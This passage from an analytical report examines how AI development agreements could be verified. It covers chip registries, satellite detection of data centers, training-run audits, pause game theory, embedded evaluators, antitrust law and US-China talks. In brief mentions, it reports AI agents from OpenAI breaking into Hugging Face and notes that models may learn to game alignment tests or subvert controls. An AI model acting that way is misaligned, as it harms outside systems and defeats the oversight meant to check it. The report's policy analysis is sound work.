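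Timing signals could also help verify a registered chip's location. Servers at known places would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. This would detect a chip smuggled to another continent, but probably not one moved to an undeclared building in the next town.

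A registry of new chips does not cover those already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would have to look for the buildings that house these chips, and smaller buildings are harder to recognize. The training times below assume, as before, that each H100 chip runs at 40 percent of its top speed.

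| H100 chips | Power | Time to perform 10^25 operations | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | A very large site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1 month | Cooling towers unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

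An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite pictures and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may detect more. But the owners in Clymer's sample were not trying to hide their data centers, and a government that was trying would hide a site better. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

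Electricity records can narrow the search for data centers, if the inspected country hands them over. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters and cryptocurrency mines. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power.

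### Seeing what known chips do

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centers now. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge that within two years both sides could be jointly monitoring everything that enters or leaves these sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile plants under the START treaty. Cameras inside would show whether anyone had removed or altered a chip, but none of these measures would reveal which program the chips were running.

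Power use and network traffic give some indication of that. Software that looks for the typical patterns of AI training has identified it with 95 percent accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work. Even without disguise, 95 percent may be too low. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were forbidden training runs, and the software misclassified 5 percent of those runs and 5 percent of the other jobs, it would catch nine or ten of the runs and raise about 50 false alarms.

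Training records would provide stronger evidence. A developer would regularly save the model's weights, along with a list of the data used since the last save. For each save, it would give inspectors a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does but doesn't reveal its contents. To detect a false description of a declared run, inspectors could later pick a stretch of training, repeat it from one saved copy and check that the result matches the next.

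Inspectors would also need to account for the chips' time, because checking only the runs a developer declares would miss any undeclared run. In 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for only 18 million, the other 3.6 million are enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations. Researchers have not yet developed secure and efficient versions of these protocols.

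A meter on each chip could count the chip's operations directly. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices attached to the network cables, which engineers might design and install within months. These devices could use older technology that both sides can build together or take apart. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. The fingerprints are only raw evidence, so other tools would be needed to determine whether the activity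 broke a rule.

### Watching the research

Small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the new algorithmic methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size, so most of the paper's 28 measures concern people, code or the use of declared chips.

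Perhaps a few tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants. Governments could also reward informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Both measures are ready to use, but governments can't control when an insider will defect. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled after a family quarrel.

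Known developers could host resident inspectors, similar to the embedded evaluators that some companies have promised to admit. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. In an AI company, inspectors could follow research plans and experiments, while an AI system read the code and reported only what looked like a violation. The inspectors would have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

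Scher also proposes searching large declared training runs for methods nobody has seen before. A secret team might discover a better algorithm with eight chips, but would need far more chips to build a frontier model with it. Reviewers could notice the new method if the team borrowed a declared cluster, but not if it had a large secret one. This is one reason Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

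Automation would make such a project even harder to expose. Once AI systems can do most research, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any researchers who might talk. Inspectors could monitor what models were working on if they ran on declared chips, but not if they ran on undeclared ones.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Discovering a violation only helps if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, examines a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly continued, it would need 12 months to catch up, not six, because it initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's methods and has less left to copy as the gap closes.

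That time shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and keeps the square-root rule from the earlier model, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that started cheating after a year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

To find out how much monitoring this requires, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own program and both end up in the open race. When the chance of discovery is p, cheating is worth

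3.2 − 2.2p

This is no better than the pause if p is at least 32 percent. If discoveries arrive at a rate of m a month and the response window is w months, then

p = 1 − e^(−mw), so the required m = 0.383/w

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. This monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. A country won't accept a reduction of more than 1.5, because its payoff from a pause is only 1.5 higher than from a race.

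| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9 of the pause, when the window is down to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept that cost.

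The required 32 percent chance of discovery is a modest standard. Three independent checks, each with a 15 percent chance of exposing a secret program in time, would together have a 39 percent chance. But a government may want a higher chance than the 32 percent that deters in theory, since an advance attempted anyway would still succeed about two times in three. At Gan's prices, a 90 percent chance of discovery would cost 5.2 on the first day, more than three times what either country gains from the pause.

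Of the remedies Gan tests, cheaper monitoring prolongs the agreement the most. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until at least month 31.8 of a planned 36, when a country that started cheating could no longer catch up before the pause ended. If it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. The countries can also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check this, which makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. With a two-month delay between discovering a violation and restarting development, it lasts only until month 10.9.

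Faster chip growth also shortens the agreement, which would last only until month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months. In this model, the window would stop shrinking if neither country added any chips, so limiting chip production might do more to sustain a long pause than adding inspectors.

Closely matched rivals leave less time for an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement to begin at Gan's original monitoring cost. Extreme danger can also hinder an agreement. If an open race had an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheater continue than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be less deadly and the threat believable, but the agreement would then last only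 from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The exact dates deserve little weight, because no evidence supports the payoffs. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the paused leader, yet in the same scenario a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it requires only that chips accumulate during the pause and that a cheater can use them.

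### What inspectors might give away

Gan counts the money and effort spent on monitoring, but not the risk of exposing secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider that risk the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but if it reveals too much, the inspecting country may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. In their model, if inspections carried no such risk, countries could always reach a deal, because the inspected country could grant more access until the other was satisfied.

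Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam. The inspections that remained could not prove that the programs had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed weaknesses in its forces. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without permission.

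Transparency and security conflict most when the restricted activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are nearby. Much of AI development fits this description. Permitted and forbidden programs run on the same chips, and a single data center may hold company secrets, customers' files and an intelligence agency's work.

- **Model weights:** An inspector who copied them would give a rival the finished model. This would be worse than most leaks about a weapon, which still leave the rival to build its own.
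- **Algorithms:** An inspector could memorize a useful idea from a few lines of training code. A follower that learned it would catch up sooner, which would shorten the response window that the inspections were meant to protect.
- **Data center locations:** A complete register would also be a list of targets for sabotage or missiles. It would add little for giant commercial sites, which satellites already show, but a lot for small military ones.

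Harack and colleagues propose a way to check computations without showing them to the other side. Devices in the inspected data center record hashes of its data and programs. Later, the owner sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data center that both countries built and guard. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, then test them for forbidden training. The inspecting country receives only the result, which can be a plain yes or no.

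A single yes-or-no answer reveals almost nothing about weights or algorithms, but a rival that could ask thousands of questions it chose itself might learn a lot about them. Both sides would therefore need some control over the tests. The neutral data center would also be a prime target for spies. Its builders could not fully examine an advanced chip for hidden features without destroying it, and researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of ordinary processors. Ansari argues that verification equipment needs to show signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, rather than resist every attack. That standard is reasonable for detecting cheating, but it protects developers less well, because their weights may already have leaked by the time the tampering is found.

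Hashes do not hide where a data center is. For sensitive sites, Harack and colleagues suggest exploring data centers built in containers, which inspectors could check and then keep monitoring after the owner moved them to an undisclosed location. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other military secrets. Any country could start doing this before a treaty exists.

### If algorithms drive progress

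Checks on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After about two years, training it would take 10^25 operations, and after about four years, 10^24. A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, would need more than nine months for the first of these runs, one month for the second and three days for the third. After those four years, a site with only 1,000 H100s could train the model in a month.

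Any fixed limit would therefore become too high. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training runs above limits of 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and the strictest agreement would monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Kaplan's low figures for Claude's training runs support a limit near the lower end of that range, where hidden sites are hardest to find.

An agreement that also restricted research would slow this erosion. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Controlling the big clusters would also make some of the most important algorithmic improvements harder to discover, because they show their full benefit only in large training runs.

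As better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous training run needs, the search for hidden sites is the first check to fail. Inspectors could still monitor the chips they were already watching, but this would be more expensive because more sites would need close attention. If every new chip were registered and tracked, inspectors would need to search only for chips that were already missing when the agreement began. Starting to count chips now would therefore help, while training a frontier model still takes a building large enough to see from space.

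## Agreements between AI companies

American AI companies can check on one another more easily than rival states can, because they are subject to the same courts and can let in the same outside experts. By December 2026, two of them had let embedded evaluators examine their safety work, but no two had announced an agreement to limit how fast they advance. The possible terms of such an agreement differ in how much each company would need to know about the others.

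| Possible term | What each company must know about the others | Closest thing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common safety standards | Whether they run the agreed tests and keep the agreed safeguards | A voluntary accord with six companies |
| Notice of dangerous capabilities | What their unreleased models can do in a few fields | Confidential sharing through an industry body |
| A wait before new models help with research | When each model was ready and what staff used it for | Anthropic's own 14-day rule |
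| A limit on capability | How capable their best internal models are, on one scale | A proposal from OpenAI |
| A joint pause after an agreed event | Whether the event has happened and whether everyone has stopped | Nothing |

### Common standards and warnings

The broadest agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed on September 29. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

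None of these promises concerns speed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text also does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could each pass an audit without learning whether the other was as careful. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which could fill that gap.

Written standards are easy to satisfy on paper. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could design a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to game them. For now, companies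 could much more easily verify a rival's promise to run certain tests before each training run than a promise that its models are safe.

The main channel for warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that learns a rival has found such a capability can check its own models for it before releasing them. But the company also learns that the capability is achievable, which could encourage it to hurry. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the members share. The agreement does not cover training schedules.

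### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the way to verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic began admitting them on October 15. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

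OpenAI followed on November 16 with a more limited arrangement. It covers four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** is examining misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks.
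- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

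Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the most important omission for a pacing agreement. If OpenAI promised to start no large training run before March, no evaluator would have the job of confirming that it had waited.

Anthropic's evaluators could probably see such a thing, but its rivals would not automatically hear about it. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled came from a separate project, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced.

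To decide whether to keep slowing down, a rival needs to know whether Anthropic has kept to an agreed limit, not the research details that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. METR has people inside both companies and could in principle tell each whether the other has complied, but the present rules don't provide for this. Anthropic withholds its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. A joint agreement could keep these restrictions, which protect trade secrets, while allowing evaluators to share one agreed answer. It would also have to change who picks the evaluators, because each company now chooses its own, which gives a suspicious rival a reason to discount a favorable answer.

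### Waiting periods and limits on capability

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in capabilities research, but the wait doesn't apply to safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Freedom Bunker reports in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

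The effect of a wait depends on how fast that loop runs. If a developer finished a better model every 180 days, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers one model behind for half the time. If it finished one every 45 days, the same wait would keep them two models behind all the time, while a 14-day wait would keep them one model behind for less than a third of the time. A fixed wait therefore hardly affects a slow developer and holds back a fast one much more, as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement should.

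An agreement on waiting would require each company to know when its rivals' models were ready and what their staff did with them. An evaluator who could read the logs of internal use could check most of this, but satellite images and chip counts would be useless. Defining when a model is ready would be harder, because developers save copies throughout training, and one could put a nearly finished copy to work weeks before starting the waiting period. The exemption for safety research would also be hard to police, because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful.

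OpenAI's statement of November 30 proposed limiting capability instead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes a system of tiers in which a company could move up only after proving that it had protected itself against the risks of the next tier. It would first have to prove that people can see and understand what the model is doing. The limit would rise as safety methods improved.

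OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which is calculated from pretraining loss, and promised to publish its own results regularly. But a cap based on perplexity could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, because perplexity doesn't measure the resulting gains.

Amodei proposes something similar. He would rather bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards than limit the computing power they spend on capabilities. Both companies therefore favor conditions that become stricter as models improve. They differ over who decides whether a company has met them. Amodei wants an agency to set the thresholds, while OpenAI's statement leaves the government's role open.

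### A pause that starts with an agreed event

A company might agree more readily to a pause triggered by a future event than to one today, particularly if it doubts that the event will ever happen. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already worked out such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain research and notifies the others, who stop related work too. They resume once they have adequate precautions. A developer therefore doesn't fall behind by reporting a danger, so it has less reason to avoid looking for one.

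The hard part is agreeing that the event has occurred. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated AI research, and METR checked the company's August assessment against private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. So Anthropic and a reviewer with unusually good access disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold. Competitors, who would have money at stake and less information, would probably find it harder to agree.

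The companies could avoid the argument by choosing an event that anyone can recognize, such as an AI system attacking outsiders without instructions. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. But an agreement that takes effect only after an attack cannot prevent the first one. It could take effect earlier if the companies named a panel in advance, accepted its decision, and trusted it with evidence they now redact.

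### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have already made their precautions conditional on what others do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

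Anthropic also weakened its commitment to pause. Its original 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The reasoning is understandable, because if a rival has released a model that helps people build biological weapons, one careful company can do little to keep that help from the public. The clauses could even discourage carelessness, since a company that values its rivals' precautions would know that dropping its own might lead them to drop theirs. However, each company decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short, and it may know little about the rival's safeguards. Two companies that wrongly suspected each other could both loosen their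 rules. Requiring an evaluator to confirm that a rival has fallen short before a company uses such a clause would make that mistake less likely.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, has prohibited agreements that unreasonably restrain trade since 1890. Competitors that agree to produce less usually violate it, and a court could view an agreement to train fewer models or release them later in much the same way. Exchanging detailed plans for future products can also be unlawful if it weakens competition, even when the companies don't agree to limit training or releases.

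Agreements between AI companies to pace development may violate antitrust law even if their purpose is good. American engineers once had a rule against competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Regulators have also challenged agreements about technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI company could argue that those agreements made products worse for the public, while pacing would make AI products safer, but relying on that argument would be a considerable risk.

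Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He is right about steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, publishing its loss figures or adopting a 14-day wait. But OpenAI might still need legislation or an exemption before it could agree with Anthropic that both companies will delay.

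The companies have several legal routes:

- **A business review letter.** They could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favorable answer would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.
- **The Defense Production Act.** The government can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defense and give participants a defense against antitrust claims. It used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.
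- **A common auditor.** In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, all the developers hire the same auditor. Rivals would then see less of each other's plans, although a shared agreement to stop could still be unlawful.
- **A statute.** If Congress imposed the waiting period itself, each company would simply be obeying the law. Companies may lawfully lobby for such a law together.

A statute is the safest route and probably the slowest. Amodei wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime because AI is advancing so quickly, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Asking for a business review letter would require little of the companies and would show how much the government would tolerate.

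Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to an antitrust waiver for a different reason. He argued that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such an important technology. A limit that applied only to the most advanced models would leave Cohere free to catch up, but Cohere would have had no say in where it was set.

### Companies outside the agreement

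All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos (*Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). An agreement among the same six companies would leave out Microsoft, a serious competitor at least in pretraining, and every Chinese developer.

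The less the leaders slow down, the longer they could hold to an agreement. Epoch AI found a gap of 8 points between the leaders and outsiders. Outsiders gaining 2 points a month, the frontier's recent pace, would catch up in four months if the leaders stopped, eight months if the leaders halved their speed and 16 months if the leaders slowed by a quarter. They would probably take longer, since they learn partly from the leaders' new models. A modest limit could therefore last long enough to be useful even if no outsider joined, but a full pause would soon need outsiders to join.

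Open-weight developers threaten some terms of an agreement more than others. A promise to withhold a dangerous capability from the public loses most of its value once a developer outside the agreement publishes a model that has it. A waiting period is more durable because it limits how each company uses its best models in its own research, and using them that way doesn't become safer when another developer does it too.

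An outsider that catches up won't necessarily end the agreement, because it may then have its own reason to pace itself, like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a newcomer whose managers thought the danger was slight would keep going, and the members would have to let it overtake them, resume racing or ask their government to restrain it. The members would be wise to agree in advance how close an outsider must come before they may leave, and who decides when it has come that close. Otherwise, any member that wanted to quit could use a new model from Alibaba or Microsoft as an excuse.

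## Agreements between the United States and China

No court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, as one could between American companies, so an agreement lasts only while each government prefers it to what would follow a breakdown. By December 2026 the two governments had set up talks on AI risks, agreed to warn each other of accidents and reached an unwritten understanding about military AI, but neither had promised to slow down.

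### What the two governments have said

Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. After Xi visited Washington later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He said that a country in front doesn't "open it up" and put the American lead at a year or more, which is longer than most published estimates.

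The same visit produced the first two agreements. In a fact sheet of September 24, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The fact sheet uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence".

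On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

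Trump's tone had changed by the Shenzhen summit, where he called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". He still opposed international rules that might stifle AI, and he has not accepted any limit on the speed of its development.

The incident channel could be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid or banks, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion isn't a deliberate attack. Denying intent would be easy, and a real attacker would do it too. Logs from the developer would make the denial more convincing, but the developer might not want to hand them over. The two sides also have to settle what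 counts as an incident and who responds when the other side reports one.

### Beijing's case

China replied to Amodei's essay that the call for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook", a reply Alberto attributes to Xi. The state newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and regulatory monopolies, protect Washington's hegemony at the frontier, and exclude China from the global governance of AI.

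Amodei's essay partly supports this reading. Under his plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards first, and their governments would approach China afterwards. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met to discuss shared risks, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again. A Chinese official who fully agreed with Amodei about the danger could still refuse a slowdown on these terms, because it would keep China in second place while the United States worked to widen the gap.

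The objection has much less force against a capability limit that applies equally to both countries, because it would bind the United States first. Neither government appears to have proposed one. Offering such a limit would help show whether Beijing objects to slowing down at all or only while it is behind.

### Four levels of agreement

Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Each level requires the two countries to see more of each other's work.

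| Level | What each side must be able to see | Closest thing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banning narrow dangerous uses | Whether the other's models help with such uses, and whether its government is secretly pursuing them | Understandings on nuclear and military decisions |
| Testing before release | Which tests a developer ran, on which model and with what results | A plan to exchange testing methods |
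| Limiting recursive self-improvement | How much research AI does inside each developer, and how fast the work is going | Nothing |
| Slowing or pausing everything | Where the chips are, what they are running and what researchers are doing | Nothing |

The United States and China would give up little by agreeing to ban AI models from helping people make biological weapons, since neither government wants terrorists to have them. Each can test the other's public models but cannot see inside a secret state laboratory. The Soviet Union kept up its biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. The ban would therefore work better against careless companies than against a determined government.

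The understandings on military AI are harder to check. In November 2024 the two countries agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a person or a program will give the order to fire. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. These promises will hold if both countries fear their own machines' mistakes more than they value speed, and each can only guess whether the other does.

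Testing before release is easier to verify, because a rival can repeat the tests once the model is on sale and may expose a false report. But it covers only released models, so it would not have covered one of the models that attacked Hugging Face.

A limit on recursive self-improvement requires a way to measure its speed, which The New Indian Express calls a speedometer that nobody has built. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest, but its estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so METR could not have said whether Anthropic had complied with a treaty that allowed a doubling. Chinese inspectors are also unlikely to get the access METR had.

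Engineers are still developing checks on chips, computing and research, and a full pause would need nearly all of them. Amodei himself thinks such an agreement is unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, told The Straits Times that any arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What satellites made possible

Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led the United States and the Soviet Union to cap their missile launchers in 1972. They could do this because each had learned to count the other's launchers. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air, but the Soviet leadership refused and called it spying. For the rest of the decade American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's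 favor, and nobody could disprove it.

In August 1960 an American Corona satellite sent back its first film from orbit. Within about a year the photographs had helped to show that the United States was ahead in missiles. Satellites also didn't need the Soviet permission that Eisenhower had failed to get. The 1972 agreement relied on them and barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding launchers from them.

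The US-Soviet cap on missiles limited launchers and left out warheads, partly because photographs could show silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile. The 1963 test ban treaty similarly allowed underground nuclear tests, which neither side could reliably detect from a distance. Better knowledge of the rival changed what the two governments could agree on, but only for things they could observe.

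Much less of an AI program is visible than of a missile program, since satellites can find a large data center but can't show what its chips are doing. A data center can also become more dangerous overnight if someone loads a better program, whereas the missile in a silo changed little over several months.

The other difficulty is political, because a country that is ahead may not want a limit. After the missile gap ended, eleven years passed before the SALT agreement. The United States kept building while it was ahead and accepted a limit only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missile numbers. Trump's remark that a leader doesn't "open it up" suggests that an accurate count of American and Chinese capabilities might, for now, make Washington less interested in a limit.

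### Whether self-interest could be enough

Roussel and colleagues argue that two states could hold back because it pays them to. Their model has four variables:

- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far the leader is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** runs from 0, where it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** falls on both states and can be greater than the value of winning.
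- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a loss of control −C. A state that races and wins loses control 15 percent of the time. A state that pauses never does. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

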